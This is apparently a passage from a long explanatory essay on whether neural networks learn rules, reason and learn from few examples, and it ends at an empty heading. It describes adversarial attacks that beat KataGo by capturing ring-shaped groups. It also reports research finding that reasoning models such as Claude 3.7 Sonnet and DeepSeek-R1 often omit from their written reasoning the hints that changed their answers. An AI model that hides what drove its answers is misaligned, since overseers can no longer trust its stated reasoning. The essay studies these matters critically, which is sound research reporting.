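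The attacker is a poor Go player that loses even to amateurs, so it must be winning because of something specific to KataGo. The trick doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make it impossible for anyone to beat a professional. In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus mentions that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games in one series.

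Other programs have the same weakness. With no further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both stronger than any human. The attacker can't beat a weak amateur, yet these results would be very respectable for a professional.

KataGo is already a hybrid of sorts, because its search follows the exact rules of Go. If it searched far enough along the right line of play, it would reach the position where the ring is captured. But the network ranks the moves for the search to try and evaluates the positions where the search stops, so an error in the network can keep the search from reaching that position. Building correct rules into one part of a system therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole system will apply them when needed.

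### Counting liberties around a ring

KataGo's developer, David Wu, gave a plausible explanation in the comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the attack. Each layer of a convolutional network can pass information only from a point to its immediate neighbours, so an easy way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to pass a running total along the group. For example, a stone with one liberty of its own that receives a total of three from the east passes four to the west.

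For example, four stones in a row might have 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties of their own, with no empty point touching two of them. The third stone receives 1 + 0 = 1 from the west and 1 from the east, then adds its own 2 to get 4, the correct total. The method also works for groups with branches, as long as no branch joins up with another.

In a ring, the totals come back to where they started. Suppose a ring of 12 stones has three liberties altogether. After 12 steps, the total travelling clockwise has gone all the way round and reached 3. If it keeps going, it reaches 6 after 24 steps and 9 after 36, while another total grows in the other direction. The network therefore greatly overestimates the group's safety and does not defend it.

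A programmer would avoid counting a liberty twice by marking each one after counting it. A network could do something similar by passing on where each liberty came from, but this is harder to learn and takes more of its capacity. Training also provides very little incentive to learn it, since Wu estimates that large rings in any danger occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. In professional play, one appears every few years and is reported in the Go news.

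Wu supported his explanation by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo's mistake usually disappeared. This is good evidence that the ring itself matters. It doesn't show that the network counts liberties the way he describes, and Wu said only that he was more than 70 per cent confident in the general idea.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, but in the 26th a few channels (groups of units) responded very differently. Training on ring positions changed the activity of the same channels. So the network does respond to whether the ring is complete. Those channels are probably related to the mistake, but the comparison doesn't show what they compute.

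### Missing concept or rare gap

Marcus took Pelrine's victory as a reminder that deep learning systems may fail to extend what they know to new circumstances, however much data they train on. He quoted Russell, who told the *Financial Times* that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says more specifically that KataGo seems to have learned concepts similar to, but not quite the same as, liberties and living groups, which are among the few basic concepts in Go.

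On Wu's account, the problem is mainly a gap in the training data. The network learned a method that works more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and has rarely encountered the exceptions. If so, more training on rings should fix it.

Wu tried this from December 2022, starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's practice games from positions with a ring attack under way. By the following May, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo examined just 32 positions per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of its games against the same network, with KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move.

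Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked newer versions of KataGo, which had at least twice as much of this practice. One new attacker beat the best network of December 2023 in 65 per cent of games. Wu added this attacker's positions to the practice games. Another attacker, which used bigger, longer rings, then beat the May 2024 network in 56 per cent of games, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

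Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that involves no ring. The attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where it would ordinarily capture one back. Go's rule against repeating an earlier position of the whole board forbids that capture. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, and giving away the stones would be pointless even without the rule. The attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did much worse against deeper search.

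Practice on less than one per cent of games may not be enough. Tseng and colleagues therefore ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Games against the attacker made up 18 per cent of KataGo's training, so rings were no longer rare. The final KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against, at least with a moderate amount of search. But the ninth-round attacker, which was trained against this final version, still won 42 per cent of its games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

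They also trained a new attacker that had taken no part in the nine rounds. With less than 5 per cent of the defender's training computation, it won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move, again by capturing a ring. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 positions, so the defender's extra training had helped somewhat.

These results are hard to explain by rarity alone. The attackers varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. People hardly notice these differences and find all the attacks about equally easy to stop. The networks apparently needed separate practice for each kind of ring, which a player who had learned to count each liberty only once would not need.

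They may still have failed to learn the general rule because their training lacked variety. Each round added only one new attacker, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. If training included many more kinds of ring, separate fixes might require more of the network than a correct method would, which is what Branwen expects to happen with addition. Wang and colleagues thought that much more such training might eventually make attacking KataGo require too much computation to be practical.

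### The same test with a transformer

If convolution causes the mistake, a transformer might avoid it, because attention can combine information from opposite sides of the board in a single layer. Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether this would help.

Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, which uses parts of the board as its tokens. They trained it on its own games, so it could not learn the mistake from KataGo's games. It was slower to train than KataGo and weaker with the same amount of search, but they estimated that it played as well as the best humans when it searched 32,768 positions per move. It won two of three games against professionals.

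A retrained attacker beat the transformer in 78 per cent of games, even when the transformer examined 65,536 positions per move. The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, beat it in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 positions per move. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11 points.

The problem is therefore not limited to convolutional networks. This counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on passing information between neighbours, although a transformer could still learn a counting method that fails on rings. The part about missing experience is unaffected, because the transformer also learned from its own games.

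Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only a copy of itself has an opponent with the same blind spot, so nothing in training leads either player to build a ring. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that have worked in poker and the board game Stratego. They also acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better.

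The experiment shows that we can't assume attention will lead a network to the right rule. It is weaker evidence about language models, which learn from text by millions of people with different habits and interests. Text that large and varied is more likely to expose a mistake that two copies of the same Go program never expose. But GPT-3's trouble with longer sums suggests that variety doesn't guarantee that a network will learn a general rule either.

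### Whether approximate symbols are enough

In ordinary games, KataGo misjudges groups so rarely that professionals and enthusiasts used it for years without discovering the problem, but it loses nearly every game against an opponent who looks for these failures. A correct procedure for counting liberties would work equally well in both situations.

An average score is therefore weak evidence of whether a network has learned a rule. Kirov and Cotterell's network, for example, might have learned a general rule for regular verbs that it occasionally misapplies, or many narrower patterns that happen to cover nearly all the verbs in the test. To find out which, researchers have to look for cases where the rule and the patterns would give different answers, as Wang and colleagues did by training an attacker.

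The hand-written passing rule is modest evidence for hybrid systems. It stopped the first attack completely, and the new attacker never won by that trick, whereas none of the learned repairs stopped ring attacks for good. But the rule fixed only a weakness that was already known. A hand-written liberty counter might likewise stop ring attacks, but it would not fix weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

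Pinker's argument is mainly about people, so a network that only approximates a rule doesn't refute it. In the podcast he recalled an experiment by Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer who now compares symbols to the ether physicists once believed carried light. Hinton asked people to imagine a cube standing on one corner and point to the other corners. They often left out a couple, but they got it right if he described the same object as two tripods joined by a zigzag ring. Pinker took this to show that people's mental images depend on a symbolic description.

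Russell asked why, if symbols don't exist, most deep learning systems are built to sort things into symbolic categories. This argument is weaker, because people choose the categories and a network could assign them without using symbols internally.

Pinker also said that a system can't learn its own basic architecture, because "you can't learn something with nothing". Attention fits this quite well, since it gives a network a built-in way to fetch a value by its role. But it builds in much less than the rules and innate categories in Pinker's theory of language, and the designers of transformers didn't need to know any grammar to create it.

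Marcus's argument is about rules that hold for any value, so an approximation is not enough. By that standard, none of the Go networks in these experiments had learned the rule of capture. People also sometimes miscount the liberties of a large group, but someone who knows the rule can find the mistake by counting again. KataGo still lost most of its games even when it had an hour to check each move.

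## Whether neural networks reason

People in the scaling debate mostly use "reasoning" to mean reaching a conclusion through steps, each of which follows from what came before. Recounting the liberties of a Go group one stone at a time is reasoning in this sense. GPT-3 did worse on reasoning than on any other item on Shah's list.

Most tests check only whether the answer is right. But a student can guess the answer, or remember it from a similar problem, and then write down working that played no part in reaching it. An experiment on reasoning therefore has to examine the steps too, which is harder.

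### How much one pass can do

A language model produces each token by passing information through its layers once; GPT-3 has 96 layers. Each layer can work on all parts of the text at the same time, so a single pass does a huge amount of computation. But each layer can build only on the results of earlier layers, so the number of sequential steps in a pass is fixed, however long the question is.

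Long addition shows why this might matter. In 47,586 + 52,417, the right-hand column adds up to 13, so 1 is carried to the next column. Each of the remaining columns adds up to 9, and the carry makes it 10, so the answer is 100,003. If the last 7 were a 3, no column would carry and the answer would be 99,999. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on the last digits of the numbers being added, and a model that answers immediately has to get that first digit right before writing anything down.

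*ALTA* (2024), which analyses transformers by compiling short programs into their weights, includes a program that adds numbers column by column. The program needs N + 2 layers to add N-digit numbers, so a network with 96 layers could run it on numbers of up to 94 digits.

There is a quicker method. A column receives a carry if the nearest column to its right that doesn't add up to 9 adds up to 10 or more. This can be checked for all the columns at once, so a network can add in a single pass. Small transformers seem to learn something similar. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) traces carries inside trained networks and finds that they compute each column's own carry straight away but resolve a run of carries later, around when the answer requires it.

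Some tasks probably have no such shortcut. Suppose someone puts five different cups in a row and rearranges them many times, and the task is to say where each cup ends up. The order of the rearrangements matters, whereas numbers can be added in any order, so one layer could total a whole list at once. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that no fixed number of layers can solve the cup problem for every number of rearrangements, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true.

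*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested small transformers on a version of this problem with 60 possible arrangements. When the networks had to keep track without writing anything down, a two-layer network correctly followed about the first 8 rearrangements, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110.

### What written steps add

Each token that a model writes becomes part of its input, so a chain of thought gives the model more steps in sequence without any more layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps, depending on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the question:

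- With no written steps, a transformer can't handle every task in which a system with a fixed number of states changes state with each new symbol, as the row of cups does. Nor can it always tell whether a map of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another.
- If the steps grow only with the logarithm of the length, so that a question of a thousand tokens gets about ten, the transformer gains very little. The street map is still too hard.
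- If the steps grow in proportion to the length, the transformer can do all the tasks of the first kind, including the cups.
- If they can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual theoretical standard for a practical computation.

Parts of this also rest on unproved conjectures, and Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs that written steps help assume an idealised transformer with a small change to its design. More importantly, the proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The last case may require far too much computation to be practical. If the number of steps grows as the square of the question's length, a thousand-token question needs a million steps.

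Still, the result removes the obstacle that loops posed for the Go networks. A model that writes out its steps can repeat a step as many times as necessary, because the same network runs again for every token.

He and colleagues tested this on the cups. Small transformers trained to write down the arrangement after every move got every problem right, up to 128 moves. Networks that wrote down only some of the arrangements did no better than chance. When the researchers replaced a finished chain with meaningless filler of the same length, accuracy fell to chance, about 1 in 60. So the network was relying on the content of what it had written, and extra tokens alone didn't help.

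Larger models do not always use this ability well. He and colleagues gave the same kind of problem in words to Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model whose weights are public. The prompt described a series of rotations of an object and listed the result of each rotation from every starting position, so the model only had to look up one entry after another. A patient person could do this with pencil and paper. Qwen3-32B got 62 per cent right with four rotations and 29 per cent with eight. Beyond eight, no model in the test got more than 7.5 per cent. The test is a clear example of a network usually failing to reason its way to an answer that it could reach in principle, though Qwen3-32B is well behind the best models of 2026.

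### How models came to reason at length

Chain of thought began in 2022 as a way of writing prompts. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) credits Jason Wei and his colleagues with showing that models did far better at arithmetic and common-sense problems when the prompt led them to write intermediate steps. Worked examples in the prompt raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 18 to 57 per cent on a set of school word problems. Takeshi Kojima's group then found that adding "Let's think step by step" was often enough. Neither method changed any weights, so the models must have learned to write such solutions in earlier training, mainly by predicting text.

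Developers next began rewarding models for correct answers. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, count OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, as the first reasoning model. In the typical training process they describe, the model first learns to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. It then goes through reinforcement learning, first with rewards based on which answers people prefer, and later with rewards for solving problems where a program can check the result.

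OpenAI gave few details of how it trained o1. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for a similar model, DeepSeek-R1. The main loop has four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, choosing tokens at random according to its probabilities, so the solutions differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
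3. The program works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the group, (r − m)/s, where r is its reward, m is the average and s is the standard deviation.
4. Gradient descent makes the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The pretrained model therefore has to succeed occasionally before this training can help.

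DeepSeek also tried the loop without first showing the model any worked solutions. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number, the model's score went from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Its solutions became much longer during training, and it began to check its work and go back over mistakes, though nobody had given it examples of doing so. (Whether this kind of training counts as scaling is a separate matter.)

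This loop rewards only the final answer. A solution with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one, so the training does not directly reward making each step follow from the last. Over many problems, sound steps will usually lead to more reward, but the failures that critics have found remain possible.

### Word problems with something changed

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple suspected that models had learned the standard school word problems too well, since these had been on the internet for years. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), they turned 100 of the problems into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and made 50 versions of each. Anyone who could solve the original by reasoning should have solved them all. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, though the strongest lost very little, and scores also varied from one set of numbers to another.

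A second change, adding irrelevant clauses to the problems, lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and by about 17 for an early version of o1.

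The first result is weaker than it looks, because changing the numbers can make the arithmetic harder. Subtracting the five kiwis is harder to excuse. Children also learn that every number in a word problem is there for a reason, so the mistake is understandable, but the step still doesn't follow. All these scores come from models of 2024 or earlier, so they don't show whether the models of 2026 still make this mistake. The much smaller loss for o1 suggests that training on checkable problems helps.

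### The Tower of Hanoi

A second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), led to a louder argument. It tests reasoning models on puzzles that researchers can make harder one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

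The models had to list every move. They did well with a few disks, but accuracy collapsed as the number of disks grew, and was close to zero by ten. Near the point of collapse, they began to write shorter chains of thought, though they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt barely helped. The Apple team concluded that the models' reasoning breaks down beyond a certain complexity.

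Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Solving a tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens a move. That is several times what the models could write in one answer, so they were certain to fail. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program to print those moves, the models wrote a correct one. He also pointed out that some versions of the test's river-crossing puzzle had no solution.

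Lawsen was right about 15 disks. But ten disks need only 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens, which fits easily. Small slips better explain the failures at ten disks. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will finish a ten-disk tower in about 36 per cent of attempts and will practically never finish one with 15. People would also do badly if they had to write out a thousand moves without a mistake.

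The program is better evidence of a general rule than the list of moves, because it works for any number of disks. But it appears in many textbooks, so a model could have memorized it. By 2026 leading systems could write and run such a program, which makes the puzzle easy for them. The number of moves their models can now list without help is more a measure of how long they can follow a procedure than of how well they reason.

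### All 256 syllogisms

A more recent test uses syllogisms, the oldest kind of formal reasoning. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion about three terms, such as "Some lawyers are presidents; no presidents are scientists; so some lawyers are not scientists." Each of the three statements can have one of four forms (all are, some are, none are, some are not), and the terms in the premises can be in four orders. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 types, of which only 24 are valid.

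Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026), in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, tested GPT-5 on all 256 types in four versions, with ordinary words, doubled words, single letters or long random strings as the terms. GPT-5 reached the right decision in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the version. When they counted only the cases where its explanation was also right, the score fell to between 90 and 93 per cent. With random strings, it got all 256 decisions right but explained 25 of them wrongly.

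This is a real flaw, but it doesn't support the word "cannot" in the title. In earlier tests of the same kind, GPT-3.5 scored at most 46.9 per cent on the stricter measure and GPT-4o scored 82.4, so the gap has been closing quickly. Dong and colleagues argue that it can't close completely, because training stops once a system reaches 100 per cent accuracy. This would be true only if developers trained a model only on the decisions, but they could also reward correct explanations.

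Their second argument is that a model can't give two correct next words a probability of 100 per cent each. For example, if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C, and some A are C too (assuming, as Aristotle did, that there are some As). But the model doesn't need to give both "all" and "some" 100 per cent, since either word is correct, and it can accept both conclusions if asked about each separately.

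Dong and colleagues also studied Euler Net, a small network that reads syllogisms as pictures of overlapping circles. It scored 99.8 per cent on its usual test and 56 per cent on randomly drawn circles. After 19 rounds of extra training on its own mistakes, it reached 97.8 per cent. It then scored 76 per cent on a test covering every valid type of syllogism. Much the same happened to KataGo, which practised on each new weakness but never quite learned the rule. The result is weaker evidence about GPT-5, which learned from far more varied material. Dong and colleagues did not test any model later than GPT-5.

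### New mathematics

While critics were testing models on puzzles for children and students, other models were solving much harder mathematics problems. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading school competition, by solving five of the six problems. The research organisation Epoch AI had designed FrontierMath to stay difficult for longer, with a top tier of research-level problems. The best score on that tier was about 5 per cent in July 2025. By September 2026 it was 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had corrected or removed faulty problems in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but faulty problems can't account for most of a rise that large.

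The problems in these tests all have known answers, but models have since been used on problems that nobody had solved. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) mentions a disproof, in May, of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and presents ten more results. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed model on 372 problems or groups of problems.

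International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, so the 722 manuscripts don't show how often the model succeeds. OpenAI withdrew three of them the day after release because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and the other two depended on that paper, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification.

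Many of the others come with a proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks that every step follows from earlier ones. This is very close to the definition of reasoning at the start of this section, and few human proofs are checked so strictly. One of the Lean proofs is of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human yet understood more than a tiny share of the new proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, could not make sense of much of the text.

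Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Somebody still has to make sure that this statement is the real problem, and that the accompanying paper contains the same proof. Outside experts have begun to do this for the most famous results, with mixed findings:

- OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for the flow of fluids, in September. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has checked only one of them.
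- In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists, whom OpenAI had brought together, checked that the Lean code stated the right problem and accepted the proof on 10 November. They did not claim to understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The harder half of the official problem, known as the mass gap, is still open.
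- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which describes how prime numbers thin out. He had chosen the approach, and Anthropic's model Claude supplied key steps that he doesn't yet fully understand. James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99 per cent certain of the proof. But nobody outside the team had yet reported checking that the Lean code states the real hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

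Lean can check a proof but can't find one, so the model must be proposing good steps most of the time. If each of 100 steps had only an even chance of being right, a complete attempt would succeed about once in 10³⁰ tries. This counts against the objection that Lean is doing the reasoning because a model may produce thousands of bad arguments and keep the one that passes. The checker still matters, and because it is a hand-written program that applies exact rules, it supports the hybrid claim.

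### Is it only imitation?

The remaining objection is that models imitate the way people write when they reason. Mohsin and colleagues argue that training on likelihood rewards locally coherent text but not logically valid conclusions, so models complete familiar patterns. This describes pretraining fairly well, but it applies much less to reinforcement learning on checkable problems, where training penalizes a wrong answer even if the solution sounds familiar.

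Kempt and Lavie accept that models imitate people thinking aloud, and argue that doing this well enough is a form of reasoning. They think this reasoning is still brittle, because the models have no experience of the world to constrain their steps. They discuss a stronger claim by Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, that systems without causal expectations about the world can't make strict deductions. Models have since written proofs that passed Lean, and these are strict deductions, so that claim now looks wrong, at least for mathematics.

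If models only imitate, rewording a problem should cause them to make mistakes even when the logic is the same. This happened in 2024 with the kiwi problem. But GPT-5 judged syllogisms slightly better when they contained random strings instead of real words, the opposite of what one would expect from a system that relies on familiar phrases.

The written steps should also contribute little to the answer. He et al. tested this on competition mathematics by replacing the finished chains of thought of four open models with filler and making the models answer at once. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on one set of problems, and by as much as 82 on an AIME paper. Shuffling the words in the chain lowered accuracy just as much. Shuffling whole sentences made almost no difference, probably because one of them already stated the answer. When Qwen3-32B's chains were cut short on the same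 AIME paper, it got 13 per cent right with a quarter of the chain and 60 per cent with three quarters. These figures closely tracked how often the remaining part already contained the answer. So the model usually worked out the answer while writing rather than beforehand.

The written steps that help a model reach an answer can still omit some of what influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. These results are compatible with He and colleagues' findings, because a model has to write down whatever its layers can't work out in one pass but can use a hint without mentioning it. This may also be why GPT-5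 gives wrong explanations for right decisions about syllogisms, which are short enough that a model might not need written steps.

Finally, a system that only imitates should fail on problems whose solutions nobody has written down, so the Lean proofs are strong evidence against the objection. A defender of the objection could answer that the model recombines known techniques, and the Yang–Mills proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so this doesn't show that the model wasn't reasoning. A harder test would be a problem without that kind of groundwork. Witten thinks the mass gap is one, and he guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

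## Whether neural networks learn from few examples

A system that can prove hard theorems may still learn inefficiently if it first had to be trained on a large part of the internet. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell said that deep learning clearly learned less efficiently than people. He recalled psychology classes at Stanford in the mid-1980s where researchers proudly presented their machine learning results. When someone asked the psychologist Gordon Bower how many examples a person would need to learn the same kind of thing, he said one, or sometimes two, but usually one.

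### One picture of a giraffe

In Russell's example, a child who has seen a giraffe in a picture book, often as a crude cartoon, can recognise giraffes for life. He said that many of the networks that needed thousands of photographs were really learning to recognise the background.

Russell thought the child could do this because of prior knowledge. The child knows that a picture shows things in front of a background, so "giraffe" must be the name of the thing. The child also knows roughly what a kind of animal is, so the long neck is relevant to the name, unlike the animal's owner. A neural network in 2020 had to learn all this from the photographs. He compared its task to learning to predict "P1279A", a label unconnected to anything else the learner knows.

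He added that, as a matter of information theory, nobody could learn reliably from one example without a great deal of prior knowledge. If each example is labeled "yes" or "no", three examples have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of labels, and k examples have 2ᵏ. A learner can't tell two hypotheses apart if they predict the same labels for every example, so k examples separate at most 2ᵏ hypotheses. A learner with a million hypotheses needs at least 20 examples, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. One example is enough only if prior knowledge has already narrowed the hypotheses to two.

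Twenty examples is the best case, in which each one rules out half of the remaining hypotheses. If each rules out only a tenth of them, the learner needs about 130.

The number of examples a learner needs depends heavily on its prior knowledge. If animals differ in ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they have spots, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of features. A concept could include or exclude each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible concepts. A learner that considers all of these equally likely has to see every combination, because it can't infer anything about the rest from those it has seen. If it knows that the concept depends on a single feature, it has only 20 hypotheses (each feature, present or absent), and five well-chosen examples are enough.

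Russell's argument is correct, but the prior knowledge doesn't have to be innate. He expected deep learning researchers to reply that a large network would build up useful features over years of perception, making the next concept easier to learn. He thought there was "probably some truth in that".

### How a model learns from its prompt

Language models made that reply much stronger, because GPT-3 could often use what it had learned in pretraining to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

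In 2022 Catherine Olsson and her colleagues at Anthropic described part of the mechanism. Take a text that begins "Professor Quimby opened the door. Professor", and treat each word as one token. A pair of attention heads in different layers can predict "Quimby" like this:

1. In the earlier layer, a head at each position fetches information about the word just before it. The vector for "Quimby" now also records that "Professor" came before.
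2. In the later layer, a head at the second "Professor" forms a query that matches this record, so it gives most of its attention to "Quimby".
3. It passes on "Quimby" as its value, which makes "Quimby" more probable as the next word.

Olsson's team called the later head an induction head. Its weights store nothing about Quimby, so it works for names that never appeared in training, much like a rule with a variable. When the team trained small transformers, these heads appeared quite suddenly, just as the networks became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer networks, which cannot perform both steps, never showed this improvement. The evidence for large models is less direct, and copying a name is much simpler than learning a new task.

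Sang Michael Xie and his colleagues proposed a more general account in 2021. In their view, a model that predicts text well has to work out what kind of document it is reading, and it treats the examples in a prompt as evidence about this. In symbols,

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the tasks the model considers possible. Xie's team called this implicit Bayesian inference, because no part of the network explicitly does the calculation.

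For example, a prompt might list countries with cities, and the model might have learned two kinds of list, one of capitals and one of largest cities. Suppose lists of capitals are three times as common. "France: Paris" fits both kinds, so the odds in favour of capitals stay at 3 to 1. "Turkey: Ankara" fits only the capitals, because Istanbul is larger. If 99 per cent of entries in lists of capitals are right, and 1 per cent of lists of largest cities wrongly give Ankara for Turkey, the odds rise to 297 to 1. The model will then almost certainly continue "Brazil:" with "Brasília" rather than "São Paulo".

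Two examples were enough because pretraining had left only two serious hypotheses, as the giraffe arithmetic requires. But the model had already learned the capitals and only had to identify which list the examples came from. Brown and colleagues had wondered whether GPT-3 was doing something similar.

Later experiments suggest that models both recognise tasks and learn new ones. Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in prompts with random ones, and a dozen models, including GPT-3, did only slightly worse, so they can't have learned much from the labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) then reversed every label, so that enthusiastic film reviews counted as negative. Small models still answered as usual, but the largest followed the reversed labels. Shivam Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to continue lists of number problems, each list with its own hidden formula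 of 20 weights. It could work out a formula it had never seen almost as well as the standard statistical method, which needs at least 20 examples.

A more natural test used Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2024 Google put a grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and about 400 translated sentences into the prompt of its model Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, but did less well in the other direction. This partly meets Russell's objection that networks can't learn from a book. However, Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit came from the translated sentences rather than the explanations of grammar.

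None of this changes the model's weights. Once the prompt is gone, the model knows no more Kalamang than before.

### Growing up on a hundred million words

The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition for language models trained on little text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words, which is more than 2,000 times as many. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 270,000 times as many words as the child hears.

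These ratios exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a language model can answer questions about more law and chemistry than any 13-year-old can, and in more languages. The BabyLM competition offers a fairer comparison. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, many of them transcribed speech, and the organisers test, among other things, whether it gives "The cats annoy Tim" a higher probability than "The cats annoys Tim". In 2023 the winning model got about 85 per cent of these grammar questions right, roughly the same as Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens.

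So a network can learn most of English grammar, at least as this test measures it, from no more words than a child hears. This counts against the idea that grammar has to be built in. But many of the models went through the text far more often than a child hears the same sentence, and in 2024 the entries with the most training computation generally did best. The organisers later limited entrants to ten passes. The models also learned little except language from small amounts of text. Most did only slightly better than chance on questions about everyday physical and social facts.

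Children can also see and touch what people are talking about. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera one child wore between the ages of six months and two years. It learned to match words such as "ball" with pictures, choosing the right one of four about 62 per cent of the time. But none of the 2024 BabyLM entries that used pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models, and blind children learn to speak well. Sight is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

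Some people compare pretraining with evolution, and say that a child also starts with the results of an enormous amount of learning. The comparison has some merit, but the human genome's 3 billion or so letters fit into 750 megabytes, while GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes. Whatever children inherit must be a very compact way to learn, and nobody has found its equivalent for networks.

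### New letters

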